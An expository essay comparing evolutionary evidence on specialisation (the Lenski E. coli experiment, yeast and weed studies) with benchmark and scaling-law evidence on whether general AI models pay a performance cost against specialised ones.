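An experiment can hold the food supply constant so that differences in resources don't hide trade-offs. The longest-running one began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks where glucose was the only food they could use. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture to a fresh flask, which allows about 6.6 doublings before the next move. They also freeze samples so they can compare the bacteria with their ancestors.

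After 20,000 generations, the populations were about 70% fitter on glucose. In 2000, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported how well these bacteria respired on 95 carbon sources. Separate populations had lost many of the same functions, and much of the loss came early, when adaptation to glucose was fastest. Random decay should damage different functions in different populations and take longer, so Cooper and Lenski concluded that the losses came from the same mutations that helped the bacteria on glucose.

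They had another reason to doubt decay. Some populations had become "mutators", with a defect in DNA repair that can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. Decay should have hurt these populations most, but at 20,000 generations the mutators were not significantly worse than the others.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, went back to the frozen bacteria and measured their growth rates instead. They chose mostly foods on which the earlier tests had shown consistent losses. The table counts combinations of strain and food by whether the strain grew faster or slower on that food than its ancestor did. The rows for normal strains at 20,000 generations and for mutators at 50,000 follow by subtraction from the totals.

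| Generations | Strains | Faster than ancestor | Slower than ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | Mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | Normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | Mutators | 39 | 115 |

At 20,000 generations, gains outnumbered losses by 165 to 99. At 50,000, losses outnumbered gains by 167 to 119, but only because of the mutators, the bacteria with unusually high mutation rates. Bacteria with a normal mutation rate still grew better than their ancestor on most of the other foods, although they had eaten glucose for decades.

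The respiration test had misled people. It showed a decline even on glucose, a food the bacteria had clearly become better at using. In 156 of 702 combinations, it detected respiration in bacteria that were not growing.

Leiby and Marx also tested whether unstable proteins could explain the mutators' decline. Random mutations tend to make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins should work better at a lower temperature. The mutators had entirely lost the ability to grow on a food in 61 cases, and cooling them from 37°C to 30°C restored growth in 35 of these. Among the other strains, cooling restored growth in only 6 of 23 cases.

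Neither study rules out trade-offs altogether. Leiby and Marx accept that some losses, such as every population's early loss of the ability to use ribose, look like side effects of helpful mutations. They think that only engineering bacteria with one mutation at a time could settle such cases. Cooper, who co-wrote the 2000 study, discussed the new results in a commentary, *The Origins of Specialization* (2014). He agreed that there had been fewer trade-offs than he previously thought and that the mutators were becoming specialists by decay, but he still saw both trade-offs and decay at work.

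Leiby and Marx used a computer model of the bacterium's metabolism to measure how closely its handling of other foods resembled its handling of glucose. This similarity did not predict whether growth on a food improved or declined. The result did not support a version of the plausible general principle, stated in *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast*, that the more similar two tasks are, the less likely they are to interfere with each other.

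The experiment is strong evidence that a population can become much better at one thing over 20,000 generations without getting worse at most others, but weaker evidence about environments where an organism faces several competing pressures. Leiby and Marx point out that bacteria specialise within tens or hundreds of generations in varied surroundings, on several foods at once, or on a slow supply of scarce food, and that trade-offs seem to dominate in those conditions.

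### Costs that appear late

In an experiment with two foods, generalists eventually fell behind specialists. Satterwhite and Tim Cooper (2015), in *Constraints on adaptation of Escherichia coli to mixed-resource environments increase over time*, let some populations evolve on two resources and others on just one of them for 6,000 generations. All populations improved on both resources. For the first 4,000 generations, most generalists improved on each resource as quickly as the specialists did. From 5,000 generations onwards, every generalist was at a disadvantage, which an experiment ending at 4,000 would have largely missed.

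Researchers at Stanford University used yeast to work out how a trade-off can stay hidden like this. Their explanation relies on the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. An organism that has not yet reached the front can still improve in every respect, so early gains across the board don't rule out a trade-off.

*Defying Darwin's Demon*, by Yuping Li, describes how Li and colleagues labelled millions of yeast lineages with short DNA "barcodes", let them evolve under several feeding schedules and isolated thousands of the resulting types. Yeast in a flask of glucose first ferments the sugar, then respires the products, and finally stops growing when food runs out, a stage called stationary phase. Some of the evolved types had improved in every phase. But none reached the top in both fermentation and respiration, or in both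 respiration and stationary phase, and the researchers concluded that each pair of phases had a front.

They then asked whether the fronts were permanent. They calculated that if a single-letter change to the yeast's DNA could produce a type that was best at all the tested traits, they would very probably have found it among so many lineages. A rare combination of several mutations might still produce one. Evolution may therefore eventually get past a front caused by genetics, but not one caused by physics.

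In *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast*, researchers let already adapted yeast evolve further. The first beneficial mutations had improved both fermentation and respiration, but the second tended to improve only respiration, often at the expense of fermentation. The researchers considered three explanations: a change in selection, a physical limit on fermentation, and a shortage of mutations that could still improve both. They rejected the first two, so the limit may be genetic.

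Trade-offs can also exist within what biologists treat as one trait. In *Experimental evolution of yeast reveals trade-offs between early and late stationary phase*, Tarkington, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) evolved yeast with up to eight days of starvation between meals. Mutations that helped yeast survive starvation after one kind of food generally helped after another. But mutations that helped between days 2 and 6 of the cycle tended to hurt between days 6 and 10, a trade-off that a single score for surviving starvation would not have shown.

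A generalist that has shown no trade-off so far may therefore not have reached the limit where improving one trait worsens another, or it may have become worse in some way that nobody has measured. The same may be true of an AI model that is still improving on every test.

### Two weeds in sun and shade

Field evidence suggests a different conclusion. Griffith and Sultan (2012), in *Field-based insights to the evolution of specialization*, studied two closely related weeds introduced to North America from Eurasia. *Polygonum persicaria* grows in sun and moderate shade, while *P. hydropiper* grows mostly in full sun. The researchers planted 1,472 seedlings from 46 inbred lines at an open site and a partly shaded one, either 30 or 5 centimetres apart, and estimated each plant's lifetime seed production.

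The specialist produced more seed than the generalist only in uncrowded full sun, where it produced 2.0 times as much. The generalist produced more in the other three settings, though the difference in crowded shade was not statistically significant. The two species thus look like a textbook trade-off between doing well in many settings and doing best in one.

But if a trade-off had caused this, lines within each species that did especially well in sun should have done badly in shade. Griffith and Sultan found no evidence of that, or that the ability to adjust leaves and growth to shade was itself a disadvantage. The specialist may instead have lost its tolerance for shade by decay, as mutations that do harm only in shade built up. Plants in uncrowded sun produce by far the most seed, so natural selection would do little to remove such mutations. Griffith and Sultan's evidence for decay is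 indirect, and they call it only a possible cause. They think escape from plant-eating insects on the new continent may also have contributed.

### Falling behind without a trade-off

Visher and Boots explain that specialists can persist even where nobody has measured a trade-off, because selection acts more weakly on each of a generalist's abilities. This can slow a generalist's adaptation considerably.

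A mutation that helps only in shade spreads more slowly in a generalist than in a species that lives only in shade. Suppose the mutation gives a 2% advantage in shade and has no effect in sun. In a population of a million, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at about one to a million, and the mutation has more or less taken over when the ratio reaches a million to one, a 10¹²-fold increase. In the shade specialist, this takes ln(10¹²)/0.02, or about 1,400 generations. In a generalist that spends half of its generations in shade and half in sun, the mutation's average advantage is 1%, so the takeover lasts about 2,800 generations. Selection against a mutation that is harmful only in shade is also half as strong in the generalist.

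A larger population makes up for some of this. If a generalist can live in twice as many places as a specialist, its population may be twice as large, and twice as many helpful mutations appear in it. Each has half the chance of surviving its first few generations, when bad luck can easily wipe it out, so the same number become established in both populations. But each still spreads more slowly, and takes about 2,900 generations to do so in a population of two million. During that time, helpful mutations may arise in other lines and compete with it, and harmful ones in the same genome may spread along with it.

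This delay matters most when the thing an organism is adapting to keeps changing. A parasite that infects one host species can keep up as the host evolves new defences, while a parasite of five species has to keep up with all of them under weaker selection from each. Visher and Boots add that specialists can persist without a cost of generalism if organisms can choose where they live. A mutation that is very useful in one habitat and neutral elsewhere can then be enough to maintain specialists.

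Over still longer periods, the advantage may reverse. Visher and Boots note that specialist lineages seem to go extinct more often than generalist ones and tend to specialise on the more stable environments.

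## Does a general AI model pay a price for breadth?

Bacteria that had adapted to glucose for 20,000 generations were still better than their ancestor at using most other foods. Breadth and skill may also conflict less often than expected in AI models, which are easier to compare because researchers can give a general model and a specialised one the same questions. If the specialised model scores higher in its own field, the gap shows how much the general model loses by being broad, though general models may later catch up.

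### The case for specialised AI

Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that breadth must involve a trade-off. They cite a 1988 review by Futuyma and Moreno for the claim that improving in one niche often makes an organism worse in others, and Forister and colleagues for the claim that a generalist has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. The experiments with bacteria and the field study of two weeds are reasons for caution about these claims, because organisms often specialise without any trade-off that researchers can find.

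Their main argument doesn't depend on biology. Every AI system has limited parameters, memory and training compute. A system that uses all of these on one task should beat a system that spreads them over many, and if the number of tasks is infinite, the share for each one approaches zero. Because the argument is about dividing limited resources, it fails wherever the system has capacity to spare. People are paid to do a long but finite list of tasks, so the case of infinitely many tasks has little bearing on work.

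They make a similar point about planning, the search for a series of actions that reaches a goal. In the worst case, the computation needed to solve a general planning problem grows unmanageably with the problem's size. A specialist can avoid the worst cases by limiting the situations it handles, but a general planner may also rarely meet them if it works only on ordinary problems, such as a courier's route or a week of hospital shifts.

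Goldfeder and his co-authors accept what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein shapes, but they still think such a system will do better if it works only on proteins.

### No free lunch

The paper relies heavily on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods of searching a finite set for the best option. If every possible problem is equally likely, any two methods that never try the same option twice do equally well on average. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning, that all learning methods are equally good at predicting cases outside their training data when averaged over every possible rule linking questions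 to answers.

Suppose each of three days is either wet or dry, and a learner sees the first two days and predicts the third. There are eight possible sequences. Each possible pair of first days is followed by a wet day in one sequence and a dry day in another, so any method of prediction, whether "the same as yesterday" or "the opposite of yesterday", is right in exactly four of the eight.

In real weather, the eight sequences aren't equally likely. Suppose that three wet days in a row have a probability of 40%, three dry days in a row also have 40%, and the other six sequences share the remaining 20%. Predicting "the same as yesterday" is then right 87% of the time, and predicting "the opposite of yesterday" is right 13% of the time. Predicting "the same as yesterday" would also do well at any other task where things tend to stay as they are.

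The usual reply to the theorem is that one learner can suit many tasks if the tasks share some structure. Nearly all the rules that the theorem averages over have no pattern. For example, of all the strings of zeros and ones of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than the string. A specialist couldn't learn a rule without a pattern either. If every possible rule linking a protein's chemistry to its shape were equally likely, a system trained only on proteins would do no better than guessing on a new protein.

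Goldfeder and his co-authors agree that a method wins by fitting its target problem. But they restate the theorem as a claim about limited energy, when it isn't about energy and holds even for learners with unlimited computing power. Their argument from limited energy may still be right, but the theorem doesn't support it.

The theorem also concerns learning methods, and a general method can produce specialised models. DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its developers used the same method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so the method could master all three even if a single network trained on all of them would have played each one less well.

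### Negative transfer

Goldfeder and his co-authors have more direct support in negative transfer, where training a model on one task makes it worse at another. This can happen because training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, and two tasks can require opposite changes to the same parameter.

Take a model with a single parameter, w, whose error is (w − 1)² on one task and (w + 1)² on another. A specialist in either task sets w to 1 or −1 and has zero error on that task. A model trained equally on both settles at w = 0 and has an error of 1 on each. The tasks conflict only because they have to share one parameter. A second parameter that responds to which task the model is doing lets it behave as if w were 1 for one task and −1 for the other, and both errors fall to zero.

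Some large models similarly route different pieces of input to different subsets of their parameters. Goldfeder and his co-authors take this as a sign that breadth has a drawback, because such models get their best results through specialised parts. They doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at protein folding, unless it became specialised internally.

That exception weakens the argument as it applies to work. A small firm that uses one system for translation and bookkeeping has no reason to care whether the same parameters do both jobs, so a general system that can contain its own specialists still competes with the translator and the bookkeeper. The paper's source for negative transfer is a 2017 survey, which also found that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks are related. Neither finding is evidence of how large the loss is in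 a 2026 model.

### What Hassabis and LeCun disagree about

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis compared the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation, and said the brain was general in that sense.

Goldfeder and his co-authors answer that humans don't have universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every computable environment. They add that humans can't adapt to every computable task either, which is what Hassabis seems to mean. They don't think it is obvious that a brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, its time, memory and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus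 Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write.

Hassabis's claim is about what a system could learn with unlimited resources, and the reply is about limited ones, so both could be true. Neither settles whether breadth makes AI worse at the tasks people are paid to do. Most problems that humans can't solve are of no use to anyone, and a system that failed at all of them could still do every existing job.

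As an alternative, the paper proposes that AI research aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't, with progress measured by how fast it learns something new. If this succeeded, no single model would need to be good at everything, but a worker could still face a specialist model that is better than her at her own trade.

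### Clinical tools against general models

The theory allows that breadth may reduce performance but doesn't show by how much. The best-known attempt to measure this in medicine appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They used 500 items each from MedQA, which consists of questions like those in the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores.

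| System | Kind | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 88.4 | 61.3 |

The researchers also took 100 questions that physicians had asked language models. Twelve clinicians judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models did better on average and on most individual questions. The clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary that Google shows above its search results.

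An earlier version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), reached the same result with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the general models' lead wasn't limited to one generation of models.

According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study and apologise publicly. One complaint was that the general models may have seen the MedQA and HealthBench answers during training. The journal's reviewers had raised the same concern, so the researchers added the 100 physicians' questions. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, claiming that the researchers had asked for access to its system to help build a competing product and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers,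 replied that they stood by their results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required.

UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study, since the researchers had published only some of the 100 questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher not involved in the study, thought the clinicians' ranking favoured general models because those models are more fluent. She still found the physicians' questions one of the most convincing parts of the study.

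A later preprint, a paper released before peer review, found the opposite. According to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, OpenEvidence ranked first on all five qualities the preprint assessed. The two studies used different questions, graders and model versions. The preprint took its questions from OpenEvidence's platform, while the *Nature Medicine* team used questions that physicians had asked language models, so each study may have favoured the kind of system its questions came from. Spichak adds that OpenEvidence helped design and run the preprint's data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers, although none of its authors work for the company.

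The blinded judgments in the *Nature Medicine* study are better evidence than its exam scores, because contamination can't explain the judgments as easily. But the study compares products that differ in more than how specialised they are. Neither company publishes which model its tool runs on, so a clinical tool might lose because it is built on an older or smaller model. Neither study tested whether patients did better.

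Other medical comparisons had mixed results. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones, though the medical model MedGemma-27B often came second. Its authors warn against concluding that medical training doesn't work, since the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. In *Battle of the Bots*, a comparison of 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, OpenEvidence and the general tool Microsoft Copilot took the top two places.

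In an older comparison, the developers of *GastroGPT*, a language model for specialists in digestive diseases, had a blinded panel rate its answers and those of three general models on ten simulated cases. GastroGPT averaged 8.1 out of 10, against 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. Developers have since replaced all three general models with stronger ones, so the result can't show whether GastroGPT would still lead.

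### Science and teaching

Specialised models did worse in science as well. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions they had written in chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions require interpreting real laboratory evidence, such as microscope images and spectra. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four specialised in science averaged 25.0%. One of the four scored 29.0%, ahead of several general models, but the best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%.

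Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, and they included the company's general models in the test, but none of these came near the top. They state that the comparison doesn't separate specialisation from differences in size and training. All four specialised models also belong to one family, Intern. Science is a broad speciality too, so a model trained for chemistry, biology and materials science is still a generalist compared with one trained only on, for example, the spectra of polymers.

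*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general models with two trained for teaching, InnoSpark-235B and Safe-InnoSpark. On 45 practical teaching tasks, such as planning lessons and guiding a simulated pupil through a problem, the teaching models scored 87.5 and 87.3 out of 100. They ranked sixth and seventh of nine, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash at 94.6. On 1,000 harder items about educational judgment, they came last with 65.9 and 65.2, while the general models scored 69.5 to 75.3.

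Jiang and her co-authors note that within months of the education models' release, general models had matched or passed their teaching scores through ordinary updates alone. They suggest two reasons. Specialised training works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and there is no agreed way to check good teaching. Much teaching material is also public, so a general model has probably learned from it already. The second reason fits the other results better. The specialised medical tools lost even on exam questions, which have clear answers, and medical textbooks and research papers are the kind of text that general models learn from.

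### Where the specialist wins

A specialist should then do best on material that general models have seen little of, and on tasks very unlike predicting text. Protein structure is an example of both. AlphaFold, a system from Hassabis's company, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and its developers chose its training data and design for that task. Chess engines, which easily beat the best human players, are another example. Goldfeder and his co-authors use both examples but report no scores for general models on either task, so we can't tell from them how far behind a general model would be.

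In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained small models for text recognition, which converts a picture of a page into text. They used 39,680 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, and tested the models on 496 other items of printed text, handwriting, and legal and administrative documents. The score runs from 0 to 1 and averages two measures of how closely the output matches the correct text, one by characters and one by sequences of words.

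Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.911. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.833, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.820 and GPT-5.4 0.750. Cardoso and his co-authors estimate that their model costs about 1/52 as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6.

Everyone who wrote the paper works for Dharma-AI, so they have an interest in the result. The company made and sells the models, designed the test, and describes the future of applied AI as "not bigger models" but "smarter specialization". The price comparison sets Dharma-AI's own computing costs against its rivals' public prices, which also have to cover their other expenses and any profit. The paper acknowledges this. But at a ratio of 52, the comparison could be far off and the specialist would still be cheaper.

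The specialist was also built with a good deal of help from general models, whereas a goldfinch gets no comparable help from the sparrows it competes with. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama model wrote the transcriptions the specialist was trained on, and people checked a sample of them. The 3-billion-parameter model itself was developed from a general model in Alibaba's Qwen series.

Results are mixed for another family of small text-recognition models. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) describes a model with 34.5 million parameters that scored 83.2% on its developers' own test, compared with 74.9% for a general Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The general models were weakest on rare material. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 18.0% on ancient text, and GPT-5.5 scored 19.2% on handwritten Chinese.

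The general model made fewer errors overall on OmniDocBench, a test that other researchers designed. *PP-OCRv5* (2026) reports an average error of 0.026 for the large Qwen model and 0.067 for a previous specialist with 5 million parameters. The specialist made fewer errors only on two of the four kinds of rotated text. Specialists in this field thus do very well on the mix of documents that their developers chose, but less well on mixes that others chose. Legal billing may be similar. Gattupalli, in *Domain-Adapted Hybrid Mamba–Attention SLM for Legal Billing Review*, notes that most of the evidence for small specialised models comes from the narrow task of extracting a single piece of information from a document.

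### Do abilities rise together?

If breadth required large trade-offs, models that were better at one thing would tend to be worse at others. Psychologists have long found the opposite in people. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor.

In the education comparison, Jiang and her co-authors scored the nine models on general knowledge and reasoning, safety, practical teaching and educational judgment. General ability correlated with educational judgment (0.69) and more weakly with practical teaching (0.39), but safety and practical teaching had a strong negative correlation (−0.83). The researchers think that training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it less open, and so a worse teacher.

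The positive correlation depends on the two education models, which were poor at both general tasks and educational judgment. Among the seven general models alone, the correlation is about −0.3, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few models. Abilities seem to rise together when weak and strong models are compared, but not among models of similar quality. This could happen for the same reason that surviving algae can look constrained when they aren't, since a model that is worse than its rivals at everything is rarely included in a comparison.

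Averaging also creates the appearance of a trade-off. The overall score is the average of the four parts, and six of the nine models scored between 83.1 and 83.7 overall. Among models with nearly equal averages, any model that leads on one part must trail on another, even if the abilities are unrelated.

The conflict between safety and teaching isn't caused by including the education models, since the correlation is still about −0.88 among the seven general models. But it may reflect what developers want more than what models can do. The American models refused only 39.5% to 50.4% of the requests that the test's designers thought a model should refuse, while three of the four Chinese general models refused at least 94.7%. The difference was largest on content that is sensitive specifically in China. If an American company chose not to train its model to refuse such requests, the model's low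 refusal rate on them isn't evidence of a limit on what it can do.

A better test compares two versions of one model. Safe-InnoSpark is InnoSpark-235B with further training for safety. It scored 9.6 points higher than the original on safety and only 0.2 points lower on practical teaching, but 6.2 points lower on general ability. That drop might be negative transfer, though one pair of models isn't enough to tell whether more careful training would have avoided it.

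No single model leads on everything. Han and her co-authors tested models current in autumn 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that none was best in all 17 subfields of science. In the medical study, Gemini 3.1 Pro led on exam questions and GPT-5.2 on agreement with clinicians. In education, Gemini 3.5 Flash came first in three of the four parts and last in safety.

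This is weak evidence of a constraint. The top three models in the science test were within 1.7 points of each other, and a subfield had about 170 questions on average. A score near 50% on 170 questions typically varies by about four points by chance, so different models would lead in different subfields even if all three were equally good at every subfield. A better model would also often lose somewhere. If it had a 90% chance of beating its only rival on each of ten independent tests, it would win all ten only 35% of the time.

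### Equal size and unequal size

These comparisons mix the claim that a specialist beats a general model of the same size with the claim that it beats a general model of any size.

Cardoso and his co-authors tested the same-size claim directly by scoring several models before and after training them on Portuguese documents. The score of a general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.549 to 0.819, and the score of one with 7 billion rose from 0.839 to 0.904. All five models they trained in full improved.

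A model's specialism has to match the task. One of the five, olmOCR-2-7B, was already a specialist in reading documents, which its developers had made from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the Portuguese test it scored 0.823 before further training, slightly below the general model it came from. After training on Portuguese pages it scored 0.928, the best result of all.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found that a specialist model did worse than a general model of the same size. They compared a general Llama model with 8 billion parameters to a version that other developers had trained further on medical text. Each model had to choose the correct definition of a medical term from five options, using 1,495 notes from patients' records. The general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The general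 model also did better at judging whether a term in a note was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand, with 58.8% right against 53.1%, when guessing would give 50%.

The medical model mostly erred by treating ordinary words as jargon, which accounted for 367 of the 368 answers that it alone got wrong. Keng and Sun traced much of the problem to a few parts of the model that pushed it towards calling a term jargon. When they reduced the influence of those parts, the medical model matched the general one. It seems to have kept its knowledge of medical terms but become too quick to label words as jargon, a fault that developers can correct.

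The table compares the main results. Where a comparison included several models of the same kind, the table gives the best score for that kind, except for the laboratory questions, where it gives the average.

| Task | Sizes (in parameters) | Specialised | General | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Portuguese documents | 3 billion each | 0.819 | 0.549 | Specialised |
| Reading Portuguese documents | 7 billion each | 0.904 | 0.839 | Specialised |
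| Defining medical terms | 8 billion each | 74.1% | 76.1% | Too close to call |
| Spotting medical jargon | 8 billion each | 53.1% | 58.8% | General |
| Reading Portuguese documents | 3 billion against Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.911 | 0.833 | Specialised |
| Reading text, developers' own test | 34.5 million against 235 billion | 83.2% | 74.9% | Specialised |
| Reading text, outside test (errors) | 5 million against 235 billion | 0.067 | 0.026 | General |
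| Medical exam questions | Not published | 89.6% | 97.4% | General |
| Laboratory science questions | Various | 25.0% | 37.3% | General |
| Practical teaching | Various | 87.5 | 94.6 | General |

At equal size, a specialist usually beats a general model if its training closely matches the job. When the sizes differ, the general model often wins, with text recognition the main exception. We can learn little about the penalty for breadth from comparisons at unequal size, because a larger model's size can hide it. Similarly, families with larger incomes can spend more on both houses and cars, which hides the trade-off between the two.

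The results at equal size show that general models do worse than specialists, but not that a trade-off is the cause. Gemini's 18.0% on ancient text could be due to a conflict between ancient text and everything else it has learned, or just to a shortage of ancient pages in its training. As with handwritten Welsh, the only way to find out is to train the model more and test it again.

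## Does making a model larger remove the trade-off or turn it into a cost?

A general model can lose to a specialist of its own size and still beat a smaller specialist. Scaling would have this effect if it worked like a rise in a family's income, which increases what the family acquires but still leaves it to allocate that income among competing needs. A model's budget consists of its parameters and the compute its developers devote to it. A larger budget might remove the conflict between tasks, or it might only let the model perform well despite the conflict, in which case the extra size adds to the cost of every run.

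### One curve for each budget

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, describe this with three quantities. Generality is the range of tasks a model can handle, accuracy is how often its output is right, and simplicity is how little effort the model takes to understand, build and use. They draw partly on Levins (1966), who argued that a scientific model must give up some generality, realism or precision to gain the others.

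Their formula is S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β, where S is simplicity, A is accuracy, G is generality, and α and β set the shape of the trade-off. If α is 2 and β is 1, it reduces to A² + G² = 1 − S. The right-hand side is the hidden complexity, which acts as a budget for accuracy and generality. The table shows the accuracy possible under two budgets.

| Budget (1 − S) | Accuracy of a narrow model (G = 0.1) | Accuracy of a broad model (G = 0.5) |
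|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

At either budget, the broad model is less accurate than the narrow one, but the broad model with the larger budget (0.74) is more accurate than the narrow model with the smaller budget (0.70). Scaling improves accuracy at every level of generality without removing the trade-off.

The formula assumes the trade-off, so it can illustrate the idea but can't be evidence for it. It is mainly useful for showing where the complexity goes. Someone typing into a chat window sees a simple tool, while the developer deals with training runs, data and testing. Hasan and his co-authors cite Erica, Bank of America's virtual assistant, which has needed more than 50,000 updates from the bank's data scientists to stay easy to use.

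### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Their historical example comes from finance. In 2023, the financial information company Bloomberg released BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained largely on the company's own collection of financial news, company filings and prices. It did better than GPT-3, an older general model from OpenAI, on financial tasks such as judging the mood of news about a share, but worse outside finance. GPT-4, the next general model, was larger, had learned from more varied data, and beat BloombergGPT even on specialised financial tasks.

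This is consistent with the trade-off curve moving outward, but GPT-4 was newer as well as larger, and its training differed in other ways. A fair test of the penalty for breadth would compare GPT-4 with a finance model built on the same budget.

Newer models have long surpassed GPT-4, and general models have also surpassed specialised ones in medicine. Hasan and his co-authors argue that firms now have good reason to start from a general model and narrow it, because broadening a specialised model tends to destroy its existing knowledge. Building a specialised tool can still be worthwhile. When commercial coding tools couldn't handle Morgan Stanley's old and partly proprietary programming languages, the bank built its own, which saved its developers 280,000 hours in the first few months.

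### Speech and text

Better evidence comes from experiments that train models of many sizes on the same mixture of data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 250 of them. The models had between 8 million and 30 billion parameters and learned from up to 100 billion tokens, which are small pieces of text, sound or images. The seven kinds of data included text, speech, images, computer code and molecules.

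The researchers measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. They describe the loss of a model trained on two kinds of data as

average loss of two separate models − C + A/N^α + B/D^β.

C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The two terms after it measure competition, which shrinks as the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D grow. Training on both kinds of data hurts below a certain size and helps above it.

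Suppose C is 0.10 and competition adds 0.40 at 1 billion parameters, an amount that halves each time the model becomes four times larger. If we ignore the term for data, the joint model is 0.30 worse than separate models at 1 billion parameters, 0.10 worse at 4 billion, equal at 16 billion, and 0.05 better at 64 billion.

The fitted equation predicted that competition between speech and text would end with the least compute at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers tested this by training models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters on speech, on text and on both. The largest joint model outperformed models of its size trained on speech or text alone. Smaller models also tended to stall on one kind of data while learning another. One with 2.7 billion parameters made no progress on speech for about 15,000 training steps. These stalls were rarer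 in larger models.

This is the clearest case of two data types competing in small models but helping each other in larger ones. It covers only that pair, and the predicted turning points for other pairs are extrapolations.

### Languages, images and sound

Languages also compete for a model's capacity. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) covers 774 training runs, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. Adding a language tended to raise the loss on the others, but less so in larger models. Languages with a common script interfered with each other less than languages with different scripts.

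The researchers calculated that covering four times as many languages, without getting worse at any of them, requires a model with 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much training data in total. Multiplying the two gives 3.84 times the training compute. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take four times the compute, so the single broad model takes slightly less compute to train. It takes more to use, however, because a request in any language has to run through a model 1.4 times as large. If the same relation held for larger increases, a hundred times as many languages would require a model about three times the size.

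A model of fixed size may well lose some French as it gains Welsh, while a somewhat larger one can keep both. The conflict exists at any given size, but developers can pay for a larger model to remove its effects.

A later test of mixed data found no such reversal. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained 268 models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters on text, images and audio. Text and images interfered with each other. In a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancelled the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens, or 5% of the text.

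The different kinds of data also competed for parameters. When text makes up a tenth of the training data, the model learns it as if it had 66% of its actual parameters. The figure is 47% for images and 19% for audio, so a developer would need a model more than five times as large to learn audio as well as it would without sharing. The penalty that sharing adds to the loss shrinks as the model grows.

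The models routed each token to a few groups of parameters, called experts, a design that Goldfeder and his co-authors described as specialised internally. But Khandelwal and colleagues found no division of the experts between text, images and audio, and they think the interference arises because all three use the same experts.

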